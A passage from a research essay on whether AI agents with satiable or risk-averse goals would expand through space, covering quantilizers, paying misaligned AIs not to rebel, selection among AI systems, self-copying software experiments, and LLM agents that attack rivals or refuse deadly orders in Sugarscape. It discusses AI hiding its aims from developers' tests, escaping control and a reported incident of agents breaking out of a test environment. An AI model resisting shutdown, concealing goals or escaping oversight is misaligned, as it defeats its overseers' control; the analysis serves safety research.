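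That result depends on the second preference growing linearly with resources. Suppose it grows logarithmically instead, as a millionth of ln(1 + r/k). It still has no upper limit, but the whole galaxy would add only about 0.00002, and the agent would refuse to go if the chance of losing everything were above one in 45,000. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one unsatisfied preference gives an agent a use for more resources, but their argument doesn't settle how much the agent would risk or sacrifice to get them.

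An agent with many preferences might have one against expanding, such as a wish to leave other worlds untouched. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them. People also want land and wood, and too few care enough about chimpanzees to give those up.

### The red car

The hardest case Yudkowsky and Soares give for the idea that a machine could be satisfied is a superintelligence that wants only one particular car to be red. This goal has a fixed target, and a few litres of paint should be enough to meet it. They reply that the machine could still use more energy to make extra sure the car was red, and to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

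Suppose the machine has painted the car and estimates a one-in-a-million chance that it is mistaken. If each independent check cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, the first check removes 0.9 millionths, the second 0.09 millionths, and so on. Because every check removes some doubt, a machine that cares only about having the car painted has no better use for its resources, so it keeps building cameras to check again.

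But checking may carry risks. If each inspection robot has a one in a billion chance of ruining the paint, the machine should stop after three checks, because a fourth would reduce its doubt by less than it increased the danger. Checks are also rarely independent. A thousand cameras won't help if the machine has misunderstood which car its makers meant. It would need another kind of evidence, which it might never find.

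Defending the car's colour is harder to finish than checking it. Sunlight fades paint, steel rusts, and in several billion years the Sun will swell and scorch the Earth. If the car has to stay red forever, the machine has a reason to move it, guard it and watch for anyone who might repaint it. How many resources the machine can use depends mostly on how long the car has to stay red.

### Deadlines, places and discounting

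If a machine's only goal is for a car to be red at noon tomorrow, 24 hours from now, nothing more than 12 light-hours away can help, because not even light could travel there and back in time. With a deadline of a year, no other star is close enough to be useful. Unlike diminishing returns, a deadline limits how far expansion is useful even when expanding uses no resources.

AI Impacts argues that a transformative AI system may not have long-term goals, and that without them it would be under less pressure to gain control of as many resources as possible. This seems right, although any self-replicating mining machines it built to meet a deadline could keep running after the deadline had passed.

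Limiting a goal to one place gives much less protection. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that cares only about its home region burns a distant one for energy. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in one warehouse could likewise strip other planets for the resources to fill it with ever smaller clips. It would leave those planets alone only if its goal for the warehouse could be fully satisfied.

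Discounting future benefits lies between the two. Suppose an agent wants clips anywhere in the universe but values them 1% less for every year it has to wait. A galaxy that takes two million years to reach is then worth practically nothing. A star 10 light-years away, which a probe could reach in a century at a tenth of light speed, is worth 37% of what it would be worth if the agent had it today. The agent should send a probe if having the star today would be worth at least 2.7 times as much as the resources the journey would use.

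When the probe founds a colony with the same goal, the next star is also a century away, so the colony makes the same calculation. The colonies could cross the galaxy in short hops, even though the agent that launched the first probe cared almost nothing about the far side. Discounting therefore rules out Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights to other galaxies, but not the kind of expansion that Hart and Tipler described.

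### Agents that look for something good enough

All these agents choose whichever plan has the highest expected utility. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often satisfice instead, meaning that they search until they find an option that meets some standard and then take it. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above a certain price without waiting for a better one.

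Whether a satisficer colonises space depends on the order in which it considers its options, because it takes the first adequate plan it finds. It might never consider colonisation, but if it needs a million paperclips and the first adequate plan it finds is to send replicators to the asteroids, it will send them.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 to try to limit the risk that an agent chooses an extreme plan. It starts with a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a human operator might choose, and a probability for each. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1%. With that fraction, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original collection. Suppose one human plan in a million would involve self-replicating probes. The quantilizer would choose such a plan at most one time in 10,000, whereas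 a maximiser would choose it every time if it scored highest. The risk adds up over repeated use, and at that rate a quantilizer that made 10,000 separate decisions could have a 63% chance of launching probes at least once.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses satisficing more narrowly, in a method for language models that maximises one main objective while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above an acceptable threshold. This can prevent a model from sacrificing everything else to its main objective, but no amount of that objective counts as enough.

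Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a highly capable machine would remain easy to satisfy. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* (If Anyone Builds It), they imagine a very lazy person who could create a hard-working servant. Building the servant may be the easiest way to avoid work for ever. A lazy AI could similarly build a more ambitious one, which might then expand in its place. They also suspect that lazy people often lack opportunities more than desires. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from the same source, notes that many lazy people grab plenty of resources when playing board games.

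The servant is a serious problem for satisficers, since an agent that accepts any adequate plan has no reason to reject one that uses such a servant. It is less of a problem for an agent that also cares what its servants do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such restraint would be complicated to build into a mind, and that planning which just pushes towards a result is simpler and more stable. This prediction comes from their general view of how minds work, and nobody has tested it on anything close to a superintelligence.

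### Would old civilisations have enough?

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) uses diminishing returns to explain why nobody seems to have filled the galaxy. Like Hart, Vallstrom thinks the journey would be quick enough, but he suggests that old civilisations and very advanced AI systems have no incentive to make it.

Vallstrom cites research finding that people's well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, and that wealthy nations gain very little from using more materials. Diminishing returns also encourage cooperation. A forager who has killed a large animal gets little from the last of the meat, but a neighbour who caught nothing may need it to survive. If they share, both are more likely to live through their bad weeks. Vallstrom expects evolution to favour such cooperation among AI systems as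 well as among organisms, and to favour it more as they get richer. A rich and considerate civilisation would then have no good reason to do something as disruptive as taking over a galaxy.

Vallstrom's argument has a gap in its definition of diminishing returns. He counts returns as diminishing if they grow more slowly than any root of the resources (the square root, the cube root and so on). The logarithm qualifies, but it has no upper limit. An agent with logarithmic utility gains as much from going from one galaxy to two as it did from going from one star to two. However much it had, it would accept a gamble that might either double or halve its resources, as long as doubling was more likely. An agent with U = 1 − exp(−r/k) and resources of 20k would accept that gamble only if doubling was at least about 22,000 times as likely as halving. Both agents have diminishing returns by his definition,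 but only the second comes close to having enough.

Vallstrom also argues that attempts to increase certainty have diminishing returns. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and extra attempts soon add very little. The same formula applies to the red car's inspectors, with p = 0.9. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Vallstrom about the formula, but they stress that another attempt always helps, while he stresses how little it helps. Whether an agent makes another attempt depends on what it would have to give up.

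Cooperation may not stop civilisations from expanding either. Like Ćirković's ethical argument, it protects inhabited worlds but not lifeless ones. A civilisation that cared about others might even want more resources to create or help more of them. Vallstrom takes much of his evidence from humans, who have used more energy as they have become richer. His explanation also has to hold for nearly every civilisation, since one ambitious civilisation could take the space that the others left. He thinks it might hold, because the pressure to cooperate would act on all of them, but he presents the idea only as a possibility.

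### Designing AI systems that want little

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend deliberately giving AI systems diminishing returns to wealth by training them towards the utility function 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the system's wealth. This is the same curve as before, with α = 1/k. Their running example uses α = 0.01 per dollar, so k is $100.

They consider a system that has the wrong goals and thinks rebelling would give it a 50% chance of winning the universe and otherwise leave it with nothing. If it valued resources linearly, it would cooperate only for more than half the universe. If the value of resources levels off as they assume, it prefers a 51% chance of being paid $394 to rebelling, because $394 brings it within 2% of the most it could want. Paying such a system would cost around ten cents a day.

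The scheme works because rebellion might fail, and the curve makes an agent reluctant to gamble what it has. The curve doesn't make the agent refuse a safe gain, and Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that the scheme would not restrain a system powerful enough to be almost sure of success. Expansion into empty space could be close to that case, since nobody is there to resist.

Early tests show that training can move language models in this direction, though unevenly. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as though they had read them. They then offered the models choices between gambles. When the choices took unfamiliar forms, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models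 trained on the original form of the test. On the two Gemma models, the older training methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious. The training also had the unintended effect of strengthening all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

Models without this training are already somewhat risk-averse. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty at low stakes, and about 15% when the stakes reached $10 million. They are still much harder to satisfy than an agent with Thornley and MacAskill's example curve, which would swap an even chance of $10 million for about $70. None of these results shows how a model would behave if it could really acquire a planet. Thornley and MacAskill make the same point about the gap between test gambles and a chance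 of world domination.

Alex Mallen suggests a more modest use of satiable goals in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. If training has left a system with a craving for high scores, for example, its developers could give it high scores as long as they don't catch it undermining them. He compares this to feeding people so that they don't have to steal. But he warns that if 90% of a system's motivation takes little to satisfy and the other 10% is a wish for power, the wish for power would still drive most of its behavior once the 90% was satisfied. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the one unsatisfied preference, applied to a system that somebody might soon build.

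### Holding more than one uses

Even an agent that had enough for its goal might want a great deal of space around it. Because the curve is flat, extra resources are nearly worthless to the agent, so it loses little by spending them on safety. The agent with 20k would give up about 6.2k, almost a third of its resources, to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all.

An agent whose goals can be satisfied might use some of its resources for lookouts. Suppose it uses a single star and wants a thousand years' warning of any approaching fleet. A lookout that sees the fleet pass can send a signal home at the speed of light, so the warning time is the fleet's travel time minus the signal's. If fleets fly at half the speed of light, the lookouts have to be 1,000 light-years away. The distance rises to 9,000 light-years if fleets fly at 90% of light speed, and to 99,000, about the width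 of the galaxy, at 99%. The agent would then be spread across an enormous region and use very little of the resources there.

An agent whose goals can be satisfied might still stop rivals from arising at all. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI system content with a single solar system could see humans as a threat, because they might build another superintelligence that wanted the same solar system. The AI would also begin on Earth, and using up the planet might be the easiest way to get its modest share. It might therefore endanger the civilisation that built it, even if it posed no threat to humans a thousand light-years away.

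The machines an agent uses as lookouts and guards can also be dangerous, because they might break down, provoke a neighbour or, if they can copy themselves, become rivals of the kind they were meant to detect. An agent that feared this more than it feared strangers would keep its machines close to home. Knowing what a satisfied agent fears losing, and who or what might take it, is therefore more useful for predicting how much space it would hold than knowing what it wants.

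## Whether natural selection acts on AI systems

An agent's goals are a good guide to how far it will spread only if the agent keeps them and agents with other goals don't come to outnumber it. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems and favour selfish ones.

### Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. A population evolves by natural selection if it has:

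- variation, meaning that its members differ;
- retention, meaning that later members tend to resemble the earlier ones they derive from;
- differences in fitness, meaning that some variants propagate faster than others.

Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so they will adapt their systems in different ways. Developers usually build a new system by modifying an old one, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Some systems then spread further than others because they are more accurate or cheaper, or merely seem useful.

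His example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. People abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its own browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. But Chrome spread because people liked using it, so the example doesn't show that selection makes software selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system propagate its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, describes as selfish any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. Its examples include an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. A system could be selfish in this sense without resisting being switched off.

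Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect selection to favor undesirable traits. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system can do everything the first can and also commit profitable crimes, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Similarly, systems that owners depend on for their daily operations are more likely to survive than systems they can easily switch off.

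The mechanisms that make animals cooperate might not protect people. Animals mostly help relatives or those who can return the favour. AI systems are not our relatives, and once they surpass us at everything, we may have little to offer them. Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and we would not want those systems to treat us as we treat cows.

The system that natural selection produces need not resemble a paperclip maximiser. Hendrycks thinks a paperclip maximiser would do badly against rivals that don't share its obsession. He adds that a selfish agent might spread better by giving up some of its power and resources to create offspring. His argument therefore predicts multiplication more directly than hoarding, while the argument from instrumental convergence predicts hoarding more directly.

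### Tame animals

*The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich's 2024 reply to Hendrycks, accepts that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Because breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, many breeds became meek and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. They say he shows that AI development involves selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody guides the process. They judge domestication by whether people control reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

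A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army may want lethal machines.

Domestication doesn't prevent expansion. According to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Cattle and sheep occupy a lot of land because people want meat, milk and wool. Tame AI systems could likewise fill every data centre, and perhaps other planets, if their owners found them useful. The owners would be choosing that expansion, so predicting it would require knowing what they wanted.

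### Where the breeder loses control

*Marginal Revolution's Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for offering a series of verbal arguments when a formal model would have been more useful. Even a very simple model helps show where the disagreement lies.

Suppose systems with some unwanted trait make 1 + a copies for every copy an ordinary system makes. Developers then find and remove a fraction d of the systems with the trait. The trait becomes more common if

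(1 + a)(1 − d) > 1.

If the trait gives its carriers a copying advantage of a, developers must remove more than a/(1 + a) of them in each generation to keep it rare. For a 20% advantage, that is more than one in six. If the trait doubles the rate of copying, it is more than half. Boudry and Friederich expect the advantage to be small or negative, because customers and regulators dislike selfish machines. Hendrycks expects competition to make the advantage large and the share removed small.

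Developers can remove only the traits they detect. Suppose a trait with a 5% advantage has an obvious form and a hidden one. If tests catch half the systems with the obvious form in each generation, the number of those systems falls by nearly half per generation (1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525). If tests catch only 2% of the systems with the hidden form, their number grows by 2.9% (1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029). A hidden form that began as one system in a million would make up half the population after about 480 generations. That would take 120 years at four generations a year, or 20 days at one an hour. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that could modify their successors hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

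Selection by people can produce something nobody wanted, as when antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. But this would happen in AI development only if a hidden trait gave the systems that have it some advantage.

Unlike a dog, an AI system might also understand how its developers select systems and deliberately hide its aims from them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would try this, but object that the argument presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce it, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers reacting effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. Such a buildup might happen through hidden traits like the one described above, which tests can leave in place even if no system intends to deceive anyone.

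The dispute continued in 2026, after the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on what they call evolvable AI. They object that developers will have to judge complex systems by outward behaviour, without understanding what happens inside. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years. That is a fair answer about opacity in general, but a breeder who relies on outward behaviour would miss a hidden trait.

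Boudry also argues that language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This seems less convincing for a series of models, because developers choose which versions to keep partly by how testers and users rate them. Hendrycks notes that people who reward an AI for telling the truth are in fact rewarding it for saying what they believe is true. A version that was better at seeming right could therefore have more successors, even if it had no wish to survive.

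### When competition between firms does the selecting

Market competition differs from breeding because nobody chooses what an entire market will produce, while breeders usually know what they want. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can still make products safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety. Security failures revealed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

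These cases depend on somebody noticing the danger and penalizing the company for it. An air crash is hard to miss, and its victims include the airline's own customers. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) attributes the growing safety of nuclear power, apart from the technology itself, mainly to public fear of radiation. But a company whose AI system quietly evades the law might profit while other people bear the harm. Hendrycks mentions firms that copied TikTok and pushed addictive short clips onto their users because the format was successful.

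Small differences between firms could have large effects. Suppose a reckless firm has a tenth of the market, and in each generation its systems make 5% more copies than everyone else's. After 100 generations it will have about 94% of the market, even if every other firm is careful. If buyers dislike its recklessness enough that its systems make 5% fewer copies instead, its share will fall below 0.1%. Competition can therefore help or hinder selfish systems, depending largely on whether buyers, courts and regulators can recognise the harmful ones.

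Firms also borrow from each other much more freely than animals exchange genes. This can spread a safety improvement through the whole industry in one generation, or a hidden fault.

### A trillion exact copies

With or without a breeder, a population can't evolve for long if every copy is identical. Organisms can't copy themselves perfectly. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of about one in 100,000 DNA letters before proofreading and repair. After repair, the rate in plants, animals and fungi is generally one in 10 billion or lower. At one error per 10 billion bits, a mind that took up 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) would acquire 100,000 errors each time it was copied.

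Software can do far better by storing extra information that lets a machine find and repair mistakes. A crude method is to keep seven copies and take a majority vote on each bit. The vote gives the wrong value only if at least four copies have that bit wrong. If each copy independently has a one in 10 billion chance of having it wrong, the chance of a wrong vote is about 35 × (10⁻¹⁰)⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻³⁹. Better methods need much less storage.

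Suppose the error rate after correction is 10⁻³⁰ per bit, and the mind makes 10¹² copies of itself. The expected number of errors in all of them together is

10¹² × 10¹⁵ × 10⁻³⁰ = 0.001.

A trillion copies would be enough to put several at every star in the Milky Way, and there would be a 99.9% chance that not one bit had changed in any of them.

An agent that cares about its goals has a strong reason to copy itself carefully, since a descendant with different goals might waste resources or become a rival. It also has little need for random mutations, because it can design improvements. On this view, a superintelligence would use almost no resources to stop evolution among its own copies.

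More accurate copying would greatly change what happens over a long series of colonies. If each round of copying has a one in a thousand chance of changing a probe's goals, hardly any lineages keep the original goals after ten thousand rounds. With an error rate of 10⁻³⁰ per bit, the chance that a lineage of that length contains even one error is one in 100 billion. Hanson's colonisation race depends on colonists having different values, so it might never begin among probes copied this accurately.

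However, the calculation covers only random, independent errors. A design fault in the copying equipment or a saboteur could change many bits together. If either had a one in a billion chance of altering any given copy, it would alter about a thousand of the trillion copies, a million times the expected number of random errors.

### How exact copies could still diverge

Error correction preserves a mind's code, but the mind may still change as it learns. Suppose two identical agents with the goal of protecting people settle at different stars. Both meet aliens, but only one decides that aliens count as people. The agents now have different aims, even though the text of their goal is the same. If each agent copies its current mind, its successors will inherit the difference.

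A colony could avoid this by launching only copies of an archived original, much as animals pass on their genes but not the skills they learned. But each new probe would then leave without the colony's discoveries. The colony could send those too, but they might lead the probe to the same new interpretation.

Redesign is harder to check than copying. Error correction compares a copy with the original, but an improved mind is meant to be different. The agent must make sure that its more intelligent successor will want the same things, which is the problem human developers already have. Defenders of the error-correction argument expect a superintelligence to redesign itself very few times, and to finish before it starts to spread, because it would lose so much if its goals changed. That seems plausible for an agent without rivals, but one with rivals might have to keep redesigning itself, despite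 the risk, to avoid falling behind.

Different people may also build different kinds of AI from the start, and exact copying would preserve those differences. If one kind makes even slightly more copies per generation than the others, it will eventually make up almost the whole population, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. Selection can make the most expansive kind that somebody built the most common, but it can't keep producing more expansive ones the way evolution did at the cane toads' frontier.

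Hendrycks notes that an agent might do better to make slightly different versions of itself than identical clones, because a rival who found a weakness in one clone could use it against all of them. The agent could try to vary the versions' defences while keeping their goals the same, provided it knew which parts of its design affected its goals.

### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become selfish and dangerous if they escaped, copied themselves and competed over many generations. Domesticated animals likewise go feral when they escape and regain control of their own reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry explains that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in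 open environments that nobody controls. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that the remaining disagreement is mainly about how close such an ecosystem is, and they argue for precautions before anyone can be certain.

AI systems that copy themselves without permission would, like interstellar colonies, increase in number only if each one leaves, on average, more than one successor. If defenders find and delete 95% of new copies before they can copy themselves, each system must make more than 20. For selection to change the population, the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how many survive.

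Computer viruses and worms have been copying themselves since the 1980s, and Boudry points out that they have not taken over the internet. This is some evidence that defenders can contain self-copying software. But Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses have no source of mutation, so their history is weaker evidence about software that can rewrite itself to get past a new defence.

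A reader of *What Does AI Want?* objected that the boundary between tame and feral had already collapsed. The reader cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident does show that agents can escape their developers' control. The reader also says the agents used replication strategies, but gives no evidence of the many generations of inherited differences that selection would require.

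Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. One natural candidate would be the average number of surviving unauthorised copies per system. Boudry has doubts about the danger but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that even fully autonomous AI systems would undergo blind evolution, since they could plan their own successors. This is a good point about a single system or a well-coordinated group. But independent systems could each plan their own successors without controlling their rivals', so selection could still act among them as it does among competing mining firms.

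AI populations would spread much as organisms do if they could copy themselves without permission, their copies inherited differences in how fast they multiplied, nobody could stop the fastest-multiplying ones for many generations, and they could take the computing power and energy they needed. None of this requires great intelligence. A small program that runs on any badly protected computer could outnumber a much more intelligent one that needs a data centre, just as bacteria outnumber people.

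## Experiments: digital organisms and language-model agents given scarce resources

Software experiments can test both ways that expansion comes about. Some researchers let programs without goals copy themselves and watch how selection changes them. Others have language models control characters in a simulated world and watch what the models choose to do when food runs short.

### Parasites and shrinking programs

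In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray treated a computer as a habitat, with memory as living space and processing time as energy. He built a simulated computer called Tierra and put a single ancestor program into it. The program was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. It measured its own length, reserved a block of memory that size, copied itself into the block and started the copy running.

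The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. A program could read and run the code in another's block but could not overwrite it. Once programs filled 80% of the memory, the system began deleting them, generally starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Random changes to the code provided variation. Ray set no target for the programs to reach.

The ancestor had about 375 descendants when they reached the 80% limit, after the system had executed some 400,000 instructions. Parasites typically appeared within a few million instructions. The ancestor used short patterns of code to label its parts, and changing a single bit could turn a label in the middle into the one that marked the end. A program with this fault measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the code that did the copying. Its offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but they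 could copy themselves by running the copying code of a nearby ancestor.

The parasites copied faster because they were shorter, and they multiplied until hosts became so scarce that most parasites had none within reach. The parasites then died off and the hosts recovered, in cycles like those of predators and prey. Later, some hosts evolved resistance to the parasites, and some new parasites got around it. Other programs captured the parasites' processing time and drove them extinct. The descendants of these programs included some that could copy themselves only beside similar neighbours, and then cheats, 27 instructions long, that lodged between those neighbours and exploited them.

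Tierra had no niche for parasites until it had hosts for them to live on. Existing organisms create many of the niches that later ones fill.

Programs also became more efficient when the rules for sharing processing time favoured small ones. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that the smallest self-copying program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor cycles, compared with 839 for the ancestor. But memory stayed about 80% full throughout a run, so the population as a whole used as much of it as before, even though each program used less. At the same density, the space that held 375 ancestors would hold about 1,360 of the 22-instruction programs. Greater efficiency does not keep a population compact when every saving goes into more copies, whereas Ćirković expects efficient civilisations to stay compact.

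Selection did this without foresight. Some runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, even though programs of 22 were possible, because no small change turned the longer programs into the shorter ones. In two other runs, programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and the whole population died out soon afterwards. Ray thinks these populations probably died out because longer programs picked up more errors each time they were copied.

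Thomas Ray designed Tierra's programming language so that altered programs would often still work. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program, so Tierra is weak evidence that ordinary software would evolve if it escaped.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random bytes in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a minimal language where only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In every round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and split it again. While running, the code could overwrite itself or its partner. The experiment had no score to reward any kind of program.

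Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the soup's contents, because a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes do. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, since programs still changed each other.

Once a replicator existed, how fast it could spread depended on which other programs it could reach. If any program can meet any other, 17 doublings turn one replicator into 131,072. The researchers also arranged programs on a grid 240 cells wide, where each could reach only two cells away. There the replicators spread as a wave, which would need at least 120 rounds to cross the grid however quickly they copied themselves. Interstellar colonists would face a similar limit, because they can't spread faster than their ships travel.

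Replicators did not arise in every language. The shortest replicator that the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in a language with a single instruction, and 25 bytes long in a variant of that language. Neither language produced a replicator in billions of program runs. Yet when the researchers added one by hand, its copies often took over quickly, so the soup could support replicators even though none had arisen on their own.

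Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on this. They used a test that detects a replicator directly, without waiting for it to take over. On average, they found one after about 5 million tests of interacting programs and about 29 million tests of purely random programs. But when they drew half the bytes of the random programs from the language's instructions, they found one after only about 450,000 tests.

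Replicators still had to interact with other programs to spread. A replicator that arises by chance in isolation has nothing to write over, so it remains a single program. Knierim and colleagues also blocked the more complex ways programs could combine copied pieces of code. Replicators still appeared, but they didn't take over. This suggests that limiting what programs can reach may contain self-copying software even if nobody can stop it from arising.

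These experiments are good evidence that expansion by selection doesn't depend on chemistry or intelligence. The programs competed for memory much as organisms compete for space, although they had no goals. Studying software that can weigh its options requires a different kind of experiment.

### Language models that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language models control of characters on a 30-by-30 grid. They based the experiment on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Moving took 2 units of energy and staying put took 1, while each piece of food supplied 50. Characters that ran out of energy died. A living character could give energy to others, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The instructions explained the rules and available actions but gave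 the models no goal.

Masumori and Ikegami gave agents run by GPT-4o-mini plenty of food and turned off sharing and attacking. The agents reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers used only this model because unlimited growth became too expensive. They take this result to suggest an intrinsic drive to reproduce.

The population grew because the model often chose "reproduce" from a short list of actions. The growth looks like that of bacteria on a dish, but selection doesn't explain it, because all the characters used the same model and basic instructions. Those that reproduced early had no inherited difference to pass on.

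The wording of the instructions may also have suggested a role to the models. In an example from the study, the instructions listed a character's descendants, gave its age as "steps survived" and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". The character's notes mention "colony viability", although the instructions did not mention a colony. Models learn from human writing, which often describes hungry creatures and struggling settlements. Masumori and Ikegami think the behaviour comes from survival reasoning in human text, but they leave open whether the models form real goals or only match patterns.

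They see another likeness to living things in the energy characters had when they reproduced. Its variance rose with roughly the 1.8th power of its mean, close to Taylor's law, a pattern biologists find in many populations. But any quantity whose standard deviation is proportional to its mean gives a power of 2, so this is weak evidence of anything biological.

Another experiment, more relevant to expansion, allowed no more than 60 characters at a time. Once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, the characters run by GPT-4.1-mini settled in the richest areas, while those run by GPT-4o kept exploring. Both models had the same food supply and rules, so knowing these would not have been enough to predict how widely the characters would roam.

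### Killing, sharing and walking into poison

In a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami put two characters side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They then repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told a character to fetch treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed poison that would soon kill the character. The table gives the percentage of trials in which characters attacked, shared or followed the order.

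| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" version | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
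| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. The results barely support Masumori and Ikegami's claim that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never killed another agent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro under the original instructions.

The samples also seem very small. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which would fit six trials per model. If that is right, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the original instructions and one of six in the "game" version. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

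Killing the other character achieved little. A character with 20 units can stand still for about 20 steps, and taking the other's energy gives it at most another 20. Without food, both die unless help comes from outside. GPT-4o may have been imitating familiar stories about starving rivals. The researchers hadn't given it a larger plan that its attacks could have served.

The poison test did set a task, and four models obeyed in only a third of trials when obeying meant death. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as survival taking priority over the task. But an agent that cared only about the treasure might also refuse if it expected the poison to kill it on the way. The characters that always obeyed seem to have got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, so many may have died before reaching the treasure. To tell a survival drive from sensible planning, an experiment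 would need a route where the character was sure to complete the task and then die.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time. If training on human text gives models a tendency to preserve themselves, either these three lacked it or their instructions overrode it.

### Copies of one model sharing a resource

A group can harm itself even if its members don't attack each other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models repeatedly decide how much to take from a shared resource. Each run has five agents, all using the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). The agents try to survive and to take as much as they can, but the resource runs out if they take too much.

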